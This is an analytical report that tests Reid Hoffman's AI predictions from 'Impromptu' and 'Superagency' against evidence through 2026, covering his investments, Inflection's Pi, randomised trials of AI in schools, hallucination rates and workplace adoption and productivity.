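# Reid Hoffman's AI forecasts in "Impromptu" and "Superagency", checked against what happened

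## What did Reid Hoffman forecast, and how can it be checked?

Reid Hoffman is an American entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and was among the first funders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The first of his two books on the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *Impromptu* (Hoffman, 2023), argued that AI would amplify what people can do, and printed long answers from GPT-4 beside his own text. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest system, is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and respond to language. *Superagency*, which he wrote with the technology journalist Greg Beato and published in January 2025, predicts that AI will empower people broadly if millions get to use it for themselves.

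Some of these forecasts can now be checked, but much of both books is advice or hope that no evidence could confirm. Hoffman also had investments and board seats at stake in many of the forecasts.

### Roles and interests

Hoffman lists most of his interests in AI in the introduction to *Superagency*, which Griscom reprinted in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on the day the book came out. He donated to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit laboratory in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from then until early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn, and Microsoft later invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. He also invests in AI companies as a partner at the venture capital firm Greylock.

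The 2015 money was a donation. Hoffman told Goldman (2025), in *Reid Hoffman’s new book touts humanity’s ‘superagency’ over AI*, that it brought him a tax deduction and no shares. A spokesperson added that he later invested in OpenAI's for-profit arm through his charitable foundation, and that any gain will fund the foundation's philanthropy.

By June 2026 Hoffman was an investor in both OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic, and he thought both could win (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'*). That month he told Microsoft that he would not seek re-election to its board. According to GeekWire (2026), he wanted to return to "founder mode" at Manas AI, a startup that looks for cancer drugs. He had co-founded Manas in 2025 (Kasanmascheff, *Reid Hoffman to Leave Microsoft Board in 2026*). His board term runs until Microsoft's annual meeting, which is on December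 8, 2026, according to a shareholder statement (Investor Advocates for Social Justice, 2026, *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper*).

Hoffman announced on March 3, 2023 that he was leaving OpenAI's board, and gave conflicts of interest as the reason. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Greylock was funding companies such as Tome, which makes presentation software and paid OpenAI for its tools, and that Hoffman had co-founded Inflection AI, a startup whose technology resembled OpenAI's. In a podcast interview that May, Fortune's *Why Reid Hoffman believes A.I. should stand for ‘amplification intelligence’* (2023), he said that startups kept asking him for special access to OpenAI, which he had to refuse as a director. He also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him he could keep helping from outside.

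Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), published in November, gave a different account. Unnamed people familiar with the matter said that Altman had insisted that Hoffman leave, and that Hoffman played down his part in Inflection. Hoffman declined to comment. Whoever made the decision, Hoffman's interests did overlap, including while he was writing the first book, *Impromptu*. He decided to write it in about October 2022, so he wrote much of a book about OpenAI's product while he was an OpenAI director. He does tell readers that he funded OpenAI (p. 2) and, in a footnote, that he sits on Microsoft's board (p. 9).

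### Inflection AI and its assistant, Pi

Hoffman built a company, Inflection, on one of his own forecasts. He founded it in March 2022 with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. It was a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and it raised $225 million in its first round, according to Fortune (2023). Five days after Hoffman announced that he was leaving OpenAI's board, Suleyman, Hoffman and Simonyan (2023) predicted in *An Inflection point* that most digital interactions would soon be conversations, and that each person would have a "supportive and empathetic personal AI". Inflection released its own version, a chatbot named Pi, in May 2023. In a post for Greylock, Hoffman presented Pi as a companion that would help people with their emotions as well as their errands.

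The plan lasted ten months, until March 19, 2024, when Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and other Inflection staff. The fullest public account is *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA found that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, and Inflection and its shareholders gave up any legal claims over the hiring. The CMA treated all this as a merger and cleared it.

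The published decision leaves out the sums. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* put the total at $650 million, of which $620 million paid for the licence. Investors had put in $1.3 billion the year before, at a valuation of $4 billion. An unnamed source in BNN Bloomberg (2024) said they would still get their money back, but did not say how. Hoffman was a founder, backer and director of Inflection while also a director of Microsoft, which Fortune (2024) raised as a possible conflict.

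Inflection AI's *The new Inflection* (2024) put Pi's audience at "millions of people a week". The CMA found that Pi accounted for a very small share of British chatbot visits and that Inflection, unlike many competitors, had not managed to increase or maintain its user numbers. Both statements can be true, but only the CMA's covers Pi's market share and the trend in its user numbers.

On the day of the deal, Hoffman called it "a good day for everyone involved" in a post that *Microsoft Taps Inflection AI Co-Founders to Run Microsoft AI* reproduced. Ten months later, he told Goldman more frankly that it was disappointing, and that Inflection had concluded that a startup in its field could not train models on the necessary scale. He still believed in the original idea that a trusted assistant needs emotional intelligence as much as ordinary intelligence. The CMA's findings suggest another cause,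 which he did not mention: Pi's emotional intelligence put little pressure on competitors, who could copy much of what Inflection was developing if customers wanted it. This counts against the business plan more than the forecast, since another company may yet give people their personal AI. The forecast said only "soon", so there is no date to check it against.

### How Hoffman wrote the two books

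Hoffman had access to GPT-4 from July 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and a joke it wrote about restaurant inspectors and a light bulb persuaded him that it was a large advance on earlier models (pp. 1–5). He hesitated to write about it because he thought any book on AI would be obsolete before he started. The idea of a "travelog", a subjective snapshot of one path among many, got him started (p. 9). The chapters cover education, creativity, justice, journalism, social media and work, among other subjects. In each, Hoffman questions GPT-4, prints its replies, sometimes cut for length, and comments on them. He told Fortune that he wanted to demonstrate amplification as well as describe it. He also had GPT-4 write personalised material for individual readers' copies, and one of these pieces, which he had not checked, recommended three songs that do not exist.

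The central idea of both books is amplification, by which Hoffman means AI that extends human abilities and leaves people in charge instead of taking their place. He adds that this way of seeing AI "isn't a given. It's a choice" (p. 21). If amplification is only something people ought to choose, a wave of layoffs would show that employers chose badly, not that Hoffman was wrong. But on the last page of the conclusion he makes a prediction that can turn out false, saying he is "optimistic that's the path we'll choose" (p. 221).

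*Superagency* contains more argument and, at least in its introduction, less prediction. Hoffman's website defines "superagency" as the "widespread empowerment" that comes when millions of people get a breakthrough technology at the same time. In the introduction, which Griscom reprinted, Hoffman and Beato recall that people once feared the printing press, the telephone and the car, and that none caused the collapse critics foresaw. They argue that because countries and companies have different aims, an attempt to halt a powerful technology will fail somewhere, so it is better to steer it. They think nobody can plan its course in advance, so they favour iterative deployment, in which developers release AI to the public in stages and correct it based on how it is used. Hoffman calls someone with this outlook a "bloomer", an optimist who will slow down for particular risks.

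The historical part is weaker than it looks. One prophecy the book counts as failed is a 1961 report in *Time* that automation would keep adding to the permanently unemployed. But by the book's own summary, the labour experts behind the report expected this to happen "without intervention from business interests, unions, and the government". Low unemployment today refutes them only if nobody intervened, and Hoffman and Beato do not examine whether anyone did. Hoffman's own forecasts often carry conditions too, such as good choices by employers and governments, so the same rule must apply to them.

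### Sorting the claims

Hoffman writes on page 210 of *Impromptu* that anyone who makes predictions in the early days of a revolutionary technology is "Nostradamus" and will sooner or later be "at least anecdotally right". That is a good reason to test his forecasts strictly. A forecast that AI will bring both great and bad things cannot fail, and one inspiring classroom or one disastrous chatbot will seem to confirm whatever the reader already thought. A useful test must be one that the forecast could fail, and it must use evidence from more than a handful of cases.

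The forecast also has to be Hoffman's own. GPT-4's replies appear under its name, but some of them run straight on from Hoffman's sentences, so a quotation could credit him with words he did not write. On page 208 he lists projects he would like to see, including fusion power and the genetic sequencing of every species, and GPT-4's text continues the list with "But most of all, it means using AI to facilitate human collaboration". A few lines later, the "I" who believes in a thriving future is also GPT-4. GPT-4's text counts as Hoffman's view only where he adopts it in his own words.

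What remains falls into four kinds.

| Kind of statement | Example from *Impromptu* | What evidence can do |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | An AI copilot will be somewhere between useful and essential to most professionals "within a few years" (p. 5) | Confirm or refute it once the date has passed |
| Forecast of direction | People will choose to use AI to do better, instead of to do less (p. 221) | Show which way things have moved so far |
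| Proposal | Governments should avoid hasty, top-down laws (p. 217) | Test the predictions on which the advice rests |
| Hope | Technology will go on helping people to do more (p. 218) | Nothing, since he predicts nothing |

Hoffman sometimes dated his forecasts more precisely elsewhere. In the podcast with Fortune, he said that every professional activity would have an AI assistant within two to five years, a forecast he had first published in autumn 2022. The five years end in 2027, or in 2028 if counted from the interview. He also expected hallucinations, the false statements that a model presents as fact, to decline soon, but he gave no date.

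A forecast is borne out if what Hoffman described happened by the time and on roughly the scale he gave. It is partly borne out if it happened late, if it happened for only some of the people he had in mind, or if only half of a two-part claim came true. It is not borne out if the date has passed without the event, or if the broad evidence points the other way. It is not yet testable if its date is still to come or if nobody could say what would count as failure. Hopes and proposals get no verdict, although a prediction behind a proposal may.

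### "More human than us"

In *Impromptu*, Hoffman writes that the people of 2060 "will arguably be more human than us, not less", because of the changes they will have gone through (p. 202). The words are his own, and GPT-4 only paraphrases them on the next page. The forecast is impossible to check, even though it gives a year and a direction.

Hoffman gives no measure for this forecast. Five pages earlier, he calls technological innovation "humanity's defining feature" and says *Homo techne* would be a better name for the species (p. 197). By that definition, people with more technology are more human, whatever the technology has done to them, so the forecast cannot be wrong as long as invention continues until 2060.

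Hoffman comes closer to a measure on page 202, where he says that people have far more ways to find purpose than they did 30, 300 or 600 years ago because they have more tools. A survey in 2060 could measure whether people find their lives meaningful, but Hoffman is counting the ways people have to find purpose, and someone can have many of them without finding it.

Self-determination is another possible standard, and it can give the opposite answer. In the conclusion, Hoffman imagines a safe and prosperous future in which people let AI pick their homes and decide when they will have children (p. 219). This is not a world he would "consider a win" (p. 221). The people in it would have much more technology than anyone has today, so they would be more human than us by the definition on page 197, but less human by the standard of the conclusion. Hoffman does not say which standard should apply.

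The word "because" also makes the forecast hard to test. To show that technology caused the change, someone would need to compare the people of 2060 with similar people whom the technology had not affected, and there may be none left. The verdict is "not yet testable", and waiting another 34 years will not change that. Researchers could ask a narrower question now, such as whether people who rely on AI still make their own decisions. The answer would be relevant to amplification, but it would not make the forecast about 2060 testable.

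### Do his investments bias him?

Hoffman has a financial interest in being believed, because the companies he has funded gain customers and face fewer restrictions if the public and lawmakers expect AI to go well. His advice sometimes matches his interests exactly. In *Impromptu*, Hoffman, a Microsoft director, writes that "Big Tech actually needs to get bigger" to solve problems such as climate change (p. 207). In December 2023, a governance critic told Fortune (2023) that such conflicts are hard to resolve through recusal from particular votes, because AI now affects every part of a company's strategy.

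In the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman writes that some will call his optimism "merely hype" and say his roles give him a standing reason to play up AI's benefits and play down its dangers. He answers, in the text that Griscom reprinted, that he invests in AI because he believes it can do great good, rather than the other way around. He adds that he has seen the progress at first hand and that he watches for dangers because he wants the technology to succeed.

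This account of his motives is plausible. The 2015 donation could not have made him rich, and he told Fortune that AI would cut deeply into customer service jobs and Goldman that the transition would be painful, which a mere promoter would have left out. But a sincere belief can still be wrong, and someone who invests out of conviction then has a financial reason to keep that conviction. He has also mostly seen the work of founders and engineers at first hand, and a founder sees a customer service tool differently from someone whose job it does. His holdings in competing laboratories make him less likely to favour any one of them, but give him a larger interest in the success of AI as a whole.

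Hoffman's financial stake in AI is a reason to look for evidence from people who don't share it, but it doesn't make his forecasts wrong. User counts and success stories from companies he has backed call for the same caution as Inflection's claim of millions of weekly users.

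## Has AI improved schools and the news?

Hoffman builds his case for AI in schools on two teachers who liked it. Steven Mintz, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, had his students write essays with ChatGPT and hand in a log of what they changed (p. 24). Cherie Shields, who teaches English at a public high school, had ChatGPT comment on a pupil's essay (p. 37). Hoffman knows that such stories prove little, and he warns that "more than a few" education companies paid for randomised trials and learned that their products made no difference (p. 36). But he "would not bet against" the two teachers on whether LLMs can bring "materially better results for tens of millions of public school students" (p. 37).

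Researchers have since run many of the trials Hoffman lacked. Pupils generally learn more from AI that makes them work through a problem than from AI that gives them the answer. Outside the trials, many pupils ask for the answer. Most of his forecasts about the news lack a date or a measure, so there is less to check.

### New York bans AI twice

In January 2023 New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. Hoffman asks GPT-4 whether it is fair to say that the ban does more harm than good, and GPT-4 agrees (p. 27). He never says so in his own words, though the chapter leaves little doubt that he thinks so. He argues that if schools decide pupils should learn to use LLMs, using them is part of the curriculum and no longer cheating. He also recalls that parents and teachers in the 1970s feared calculators would wear away maths skills, and that by 1980 the national council of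 maths teachers was recommending them for every grade (p. 31).

For three years, events in New York City favored Hoffman's view. In May 2023 the schools chancellor, David Banks, wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what generative AI could do for pupils and teachers, as Klein (2023) reported in *New York City Does About-Face on ChatGPT in Schools*. Then, on September 2, 2026, the city announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI for pupils from preschool to eighth grade, nearly 600,000 children. Under the exceptions listed in *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), teachers may still plan lessons with AI, pupils with disabilities may use it as an aid, and up to 50,000 high-school students can join supervised pilots. Los Angeles went further the same day and stopped all of its roughly 378,000 students from using generative AI on district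 devices, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*.

The moratoriums are better evidence of what parents think than of how AI affects children. Mills Rodrigo reports that New York proposed much looser rules in March, which would have left most decisions to individual teachers, but dropped them after a backlash. Most American districts have not banned AI. This report doesn't rate opinions about bans, but the calculator comparison implies that schools would adopt AI much as they adopted calculators, and that forecast has partly come true.

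McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey, that just over half of American teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork. In 2024, 26% told Pew that they used ChatGPT for schoolwork, although that question covered only one product (The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds*, 2026). The research organisation RAND found that the share of students from middle school to college who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between May and December 2025, and 67% said that using AI for schoolwork harmed critical thinking (eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026).

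### Why a tutor and an answer machine give different results

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial, often cited by other researchers, that gave GPT-4 to some of about 1,000 Turkish high school pupils while they practised maths. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026), pupils with an unrestricted chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems but 17% worse on an exam taken without it.

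Another group in Turkey used the same model, but with instructions to withhold answers and give hints written by teachers. These pupils later scored 0.18 standard deviations (SD) higher than those with the plain chatbot, according to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). An SD measures how widely scores spread, and a gain of 0.3 SD would move an average pupil past about 12 in every 100 classmates. The instructions made a difference, but this comparison doesn't show that hints from AI are better than no AI.

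Contractor and Reyes explain the difference with a small model. A student puts effort *r* into reading and *w* into writing an essay, and both produce knowledge, *K = ar + bw*. The quality of the essay is *Q = w + cK*, because writing improves it directly and so does knowing the subject. The student values a unit of knowledge at *v* and a unit of essay quality at *g*, and pays a cost of effort of *(r² + w²)/2m*. The best choice without AI is then:

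*r = m(v + gc)a* and *w = m[(v + gc)b + g]*

With an AI tutor, the student learns more from each unit of reading. This raises *a*, so the student also reads more. When a chatbot writes the essay, the essay's quality no longer depends on what the student does, so every term with *g* drops out, leaving *r = mva* and *w = mvb*. A student who cares only about the mark (*v = 0*) then stops working and learns nothing.

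Their own experiment partly fits this. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and the group that had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 SD higher. A week later the gap was 0.21 SD, narrowly short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The 9% who only had it do the work for them wrote essays 1.5 SD better than those of students without AI, but when they wrote without it a week later, the advantage was gone. That 9% is only a few people, though, and they chose how to use AI.

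Contractor and Reyes put the average effect of AI on learning at 0.19 standard deviations across 14 other studies, with a range of 0.08 to 0.29. They also found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor. Four of these raised later test scores.

### What happens in real courses

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools designed by teachers. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied maths and data subjects. Classes were randomly assigned to get the tools immediately or a term later. The teachers built coaches that answer questions with questions, endless practice problems and simulated clients to interview. Most made students attempt a problem before seeing an answer. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 SD when the researchers compared students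 and by 0.26 SD when they compared whole classes, though the class estimate could be as low as 0.02 SD. These were university students whose teachers had put work into the tools, so the results may not apply to a twelve-year-old using a chatbot alone.

AI tutors do not always raise exam scores. In a university course on mathematical proof, whichever group had a chat tutor did better on homework, but not on exams (*Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough*, 2026). A trial with 770 high-school students used AI to choose each student's next problem. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a gain of 0.15 standard deviations on the final exam and attributes it more to the order of the problems, which kept students practising, than to the chatbot.

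The trial closest to what Hoffman had in mind, AI that works through teachers, is *Tutor CoPilot* (2024), in which AI advised human tutors during their sessions. Pupils whose tutors had it were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a lesson, at a cost of only about $20 per tutor a year. The researchers roughly estimate that a full year of use would raise scores on a standard school test by 0.024 standard deviations, a very small gain.

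When pupils choose their own tools, the results look much worse. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county for up to 30 months. They compared how pupils' scores changed after they started using AI with how scores changed among pupils who never used it. After six months, homework scores were 18% higher and each assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and university, which largely decide where these pupils can study, fell by 24% and 18% after about two years of AI use. The importance of these exams did not stop pupils from outsourcing their homework.

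About four in five of the AI users finished homework suspiciously fast with suspiciously good marks, and they accounted for most of the loss. Users who took as long as everyone else lost little. This was not a randomised trial, so pupils who took up AI may have been heading for worse results anyway, and the comparison can only partly rule that out. The losses shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, so pupils or teachers may be adapting.

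Rismanchian and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States. They compared the time students on a maths platform spent on word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with the time spent on graph problems, which they have to work on screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time high-school students spent on word problems fell by 31% relative to graph problems. It fell by 9% in middle school and did not change in fifth grade. College students also sped up, but not in supervised tests, so they had not simply become quicker at maths. Their odds of solving a word problem under supervision fell by 25%, though this estimate is based on only 6,698 answers and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%.

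Word problems are also where the comparison with calculators fails. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out what to calculate. A chatbot does that step too, although the homework was meant to make the pupil practise it.

It is harder to say how many pupils use AI this way. In a 2026 survey of 1,017 American teenagers, seven in ten used AI for schoolwork (Zimmermann, *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens*). Of those users, 63% sometimes had it produce an answer, and 25% had handed one in unchanged. Since 77% used it for things like brainstorming or checking their own work, many clearly do both (Common Sense Media, *Teens in the AI Era*, 2026).

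Hoffman's forecast of better results for tens of millions of pupils has partly come true. Several good trials show that teachers can improve their students' results with AI. But the tens of millions mostly have a plain chatbot, and the evidence on that is mixed at best. New York's moratorium doesn't settle the matter either. It covers classroom software but not homework done at home, and it stops at about the age when American students began to cut their study time sharply, although in China younger pupils lost more.

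### Essay feedback and tablet lessons

Shields told the New York Times that she marks 80 essays at a time, which takes her about a week. Hoffman concludes that instant feedback on every essay, even if imperfect, "could transform the work experience of English teachers" (p. 38). This claim is about teachers' hours, so better student writing would not prove it. "Could" also commits him to little, so the verdict is "not yet testable". Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that New York's new policy forbids teachers to grade student work with AI, so teachers in the largest American district still have the same marking to do. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 40% already ask it for feedback on their writing, with or without a teacher's involvement (Common Sense Media).

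Hoffman's largest hope is for children with no good school to go to. Bridge International Academies, now called NewGlobe, gave teachers in Kenya and elsewhere a tablet with a word-for-word script for each lesson. In randomised trials, its pupils gained more than three years of learning in two years (p. 42). Hoffman finds it "exciting" to think of adding LLMs to those tablets for as many as 600 million children.

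Early evidence is encouraging for children who are already in a classroom. Google's LearnLM team randomly assigned maths classes in Sierra Leone to use a guided-learning feature of Gemini, Google's own model, in half their lessons for eight weeks. Contractor and Reyes put the gain at 0.26 standard deviations on an unaided test, across 1,423 pupils. Teachers also guided the sessions in a Nigerian trial of Microsoft's Copilot in after-school English classes.

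NewGlobe's main difficulty, though, was its business model rather than its content. Hoffman reports that fewer than 1% of its teachers were absent, compared with about 45% in nearby public schools, but the company still fell far short of its target of ten million pupils because that model failed (p. 42). He also says that distribution matters far more to a product's success than initial quality does (pp. 159–160). By that rule, better scripts would do little to help NewGlobe reach more children.

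### Faster news, and more of it

Hoffman expects AI to have an "outsized, net-positive impact on journalism", mainly because newsrooms will gather, produce and distribute news faster (p. 81). The forecast is not yet testable as worded, because he doesn't say which effects count towards the net. For example, a newspaper that published twice as many stories with half its staff would be a success if judged by output but a disaster if judged by jobs. His chapter opens with the loss of advertising to the internet, the closure of more than 2,200 local papers since 2005 and the loss of over 40,000 newsroom jobs (p. 77). Slow reporting caused none of these problems, so speed seems an odd way to fix them.

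Hoffman is more specific about readers, predicting that they will like news better when they can question it, and he suspects they will then want more of it (p. 85). For example, a reader might ask CNN for the day's climate policy stories, or ask the New York Times to use its archive to argue against its own columnist (p. 87). His evidence is that he spent far longer than he had planned asking GPT-4 about journalism (p. 84), but GPT-4 is a general chatbot, not a newspaper's own service. If a general chatbot answers readers' questions, people may well take in more news while publishers get fewer readers. Anyone testing this forecast would have to measure both, because an increase in news consumption would not help a newspaper that had lost its readers.

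Hoffman prints a news story in which Vladimir Putin calls AI disinformation tools weapons of mass destruction, then reveals that the story is fake and that GPT-4 generated it in seconds (pp. 88–90). He ranks disinformation at scale as the greatest danger to journalism and job losses as the second greatest. His boldest claim in the chapter is that the first "greatly reduces the chances of the second" (p. 90), because the more falsehood there is, the more people will need someone to check it.

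People can need journalism without paying for it. The amount of information grew throughout the years in which those 40,000 jobs disappeared. Hoffman also concedes that many people want fake news because it supports what they already believe (p. 93), so more of it is unlikely to send them to a reporter. Newsroom job figures alone can't test the claim, since the decline began long before LLMs. To support it, someone would have to show that newsrooms facing more disinformation kept more of their staff than similar newsrooms facing less.

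His remedies are proposals, so this report gives no verdict on them. One is a "Fact Check" button on every article, which would send the article to an outside site where AI would examine its statistics, sources and images (pp. 92–93). The others are AI that detects disinformation and a campaign to "flood the zone with truth", modelled on Wikipedia (p. 91). He predicts that if thousands of news organisations joined in, they could "put a real dent in the market for misinformation" (p. 94). One objection is that only honest publishers would install the button. Hoffman sees that as the point, because readers could then tell which publishers invite checking. The button would work only on readers who care, and only if the AI could get its own facts right.

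### Hallucinations and "good enough knowledge"

Hoffman predicted in 2023 that LLMs would likely hallucinate at "much lower" rates "in a year or two" (p. 82). His main evidence was that OpenAI had measured a rate of 17% for InstructGPT, a relative of ChatGPT, against 41% for the older GPT-3 (p. 162). He admitted that developers had published little else.

The forecast's two years ended in 2025, but it doesn't specify the task, GPT-4's starting error rate or how large a drop counts as "much lower". Each of these can change whether the forecast was right. For example, Strömberg and colleagues cite one test in which Ernie Bot 4.0, a Chinese chatbot, got around 90% of Chinese homework and mock exam questions right, and another in which Ernie Bot got 57% right on harder university entrance questions. The versions may differ, but nobody could get a single error rate for the chatbot from these two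 scores.

How errors are counted matters as much. A model that declines to answer more often will make fewer false statements, even if it gives no more correct answers. Hoffman distinguishes nonsense, which is easy to spot, from errors that sound plausible, which he considers the worst kind (p. 157). If developers eliminated only the nonsense, the error rate would fall but readers would be fooled just as often. His forecast therefore can't yet be tested as written, even though its date has passed. A narrower forecast could be tested by putting the same questions to GPT-4 and a model from 2025, and counting wrong answers and refusals separately.

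Hoffman also argues that LLMs did not need to improve much to be worth having. When critics called Wikipedia untrustworthy, its founder Jimmy Wales replied that it was "good enough knowledge, depending on what your purpose is" (p. 159). Hoffman believes LLMs had already reached that standard by 2023, because they answer more questions, faster and in plain language (p. 161). The university trial offers some support for this. When Li and colleagues asked students how to improve the AI in their courses, only about one in ten of those who replied mentioned accuracy, though students are poorly placed to notice a plausible mistake in a subject they are still learning.

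One weakness in the comparison with Wikipedia is that a chatbot writes its answer for one person, so nobody else sees the mistakes. Thousands of people read the same Wikipedia page, and any of them can correct it or look up its sources, which is why Hoffman admires it (pp. 91–92). He replies that a developer can fix software for everyone at once, as Microsoft did when its Bing chatbot misbehaved (p. 162). But that fix limited users to six questions per session, which did not make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

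Wales's condition about purpose matters most in schools. The Chinese pupils who had AI do their homework got about the homework marks that the AI's known accuracy would predict, then did badly in the exam. A chatbot that never hallucinated would have improved their homework marks without teaching them any more.

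## Has AI helped workers and artists more than it has displaced them?

By late 2026 most American professionals use AI, and many say it helps, but it saves them only a modest amount of time. Employers mostly want the work done, so an employee who hands a task to AI may lose nothing, at least until the employer sees that the work needs fewer people. The clearest signs of harm are among people looking for their first job.

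### How many professionals use AI

Hoffman forecast that within a "few years" AI would be between useful and essential to most professionals (p. 5). On any ordinary reading that period has ended, so the forecast can now be checked. "Most professionals" means more than half of the people in professional jobs, which is easier to reach than half of all workers. "Useful" is also a low threshold, since a tool can be useful to someone who opens it twice a month. But Hoffman sets a higher one in the next sentence, which says people without AI will be "working at a great disadvantage" (pp. 5–6).

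In the most detailed test, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed about 5,000 Americans nationwide in each of four rounds. They showed each worker the ten main tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The figure was 33% in the summer of 2024, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, a FRED data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. In FRED's data, adoption in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law and consulting firms, rose from 45% to 62% by the end of 2025. About 80% of programmers, public relations specialists, financial advisers and chief executives use generative AI, but only 10% of licensed practical nurses do.

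Bick and colleagues call this adoption "widespread but shallow". Even in the task with the highest rate, reading documents for technical information, only 61% of the people who do it use AI. Gallup's polling shows a similar pattern. In August 2026, 53% of employees used AI at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*. People who found it essential would probably use it every day, but only 16% of employees did. Daily use was higher in professional services (24%) and technology (44%).

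The forecast is partly borne out. AI is useful to most professionals, but those who don't use it are not yet at a great disadvantage. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that workers surveyed by Bick and colleagues estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in May. For the 45% who use it, that averages roughly two hours of a 40-hour week. Managers saved more than average, about 3.5% of hours in early 2026 (FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*). Saving two hours a week helps, but a colleague who doesn't save them can still keep up.

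### Why faster work need not mean better pay

Hoffman expected larger gains because early experiments had found them. He cites two studies in which writers and programmers saw "50 percent gains in productivity", and acknowledges in a footnote that they had not yet been peer reviewed (p. 56). A well-known early experiment by Peng and colleagues found that programmers finished their tasks much faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) summarises it alongside later field studies, in which the gains depended heavily on context. Hoffman also had an interest in GitHub, because Microsoft owns it and he helped steer the purchase as a Microsoft director.

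The best-known contrary result comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) gave 16 programmers 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and randomly decided whether to allow AI for each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

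Coding tools have improved so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is little evidence of how they affect programmers today. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because the figure of two hours a week is also based on what workers believe. METR's follow-up in February 2026 did not settle the question. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports that the effect was much weaker among newly recruited developers than in the original group, and that METR called this "very weak evidence" because of how participants were selected. Programmers who depend on AI have little reason to join a trial that takes it away for half their tasks, so such a trial can easily miss the people who gain most.

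Even a real gain of 50% on one task can disappear in the figures for a whole economy. Bick and colleagues write the overall gain in productivity as:

*gain = Σ ωₜ aₜ gₜ*

Here *ωₜ* is task *t*'s share of all work, *aₜ* is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and *gₜ* is how much more productive AI makes them. If a task makes up 10% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 50% more productive, the economy gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%.

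Workers may keep that 2.5% as slack, employers may keep it as profit, or competition may push employers to pass it on to customers as lower prices. Jobs then depend on how much more customers buy. If each worker produces twice as much, a firm needs the same number of workers only if it sells twice as much. Hoffman's favourite precedent is the spreadsheet. In Masters of Scale's *Trump vs Musk, superintelligence, and the next wave of AI*, he said it ended the work of writing up ledgers by hand but left accountants with broader and more interesting jobs. Companies wanted far more financial analysis once it was cheap. He expects the opposite in sales, because "buyers only have so much money" (p. 125).

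Danish records suggest that little of the gain reaches workers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, linked surveys about chatbot use to payroll data and found no measurable effect on pay or hours about two years after ChatGPT appeared. This is good evidence against large early effects, since the payroll data don't depend on anyone's memory. It is weaker evidence about the effects of coding agents, which came later.

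US national figures cover the later period but cannot isolate AI's effect. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of its range over the past two years. Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that 2026 is on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Labour's share would fall like this if AI were raising output while owners kept the proceeds, but it would also fall if profits rose for any other reason. Productivity growth was ordinary and shows no sign of a large AI effect.

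### The jobs Hoffman expected to disappear

*Impromptu* is franker about job losses than its subtitle, *Amplifying Our Humanity Through AI*, suggests. Hoffman writes that AI will eliminate some jobs, "both blue- and white-collar", and that breakthrough technologies have always created the jobs of the future (p. 111). The prediction that some jobs would disappear was almost certain to come true. His claim about new jobs has no date or number, and past technologies give little idea of how long such jobs take to appear or whether the people who lost their old ones get them.

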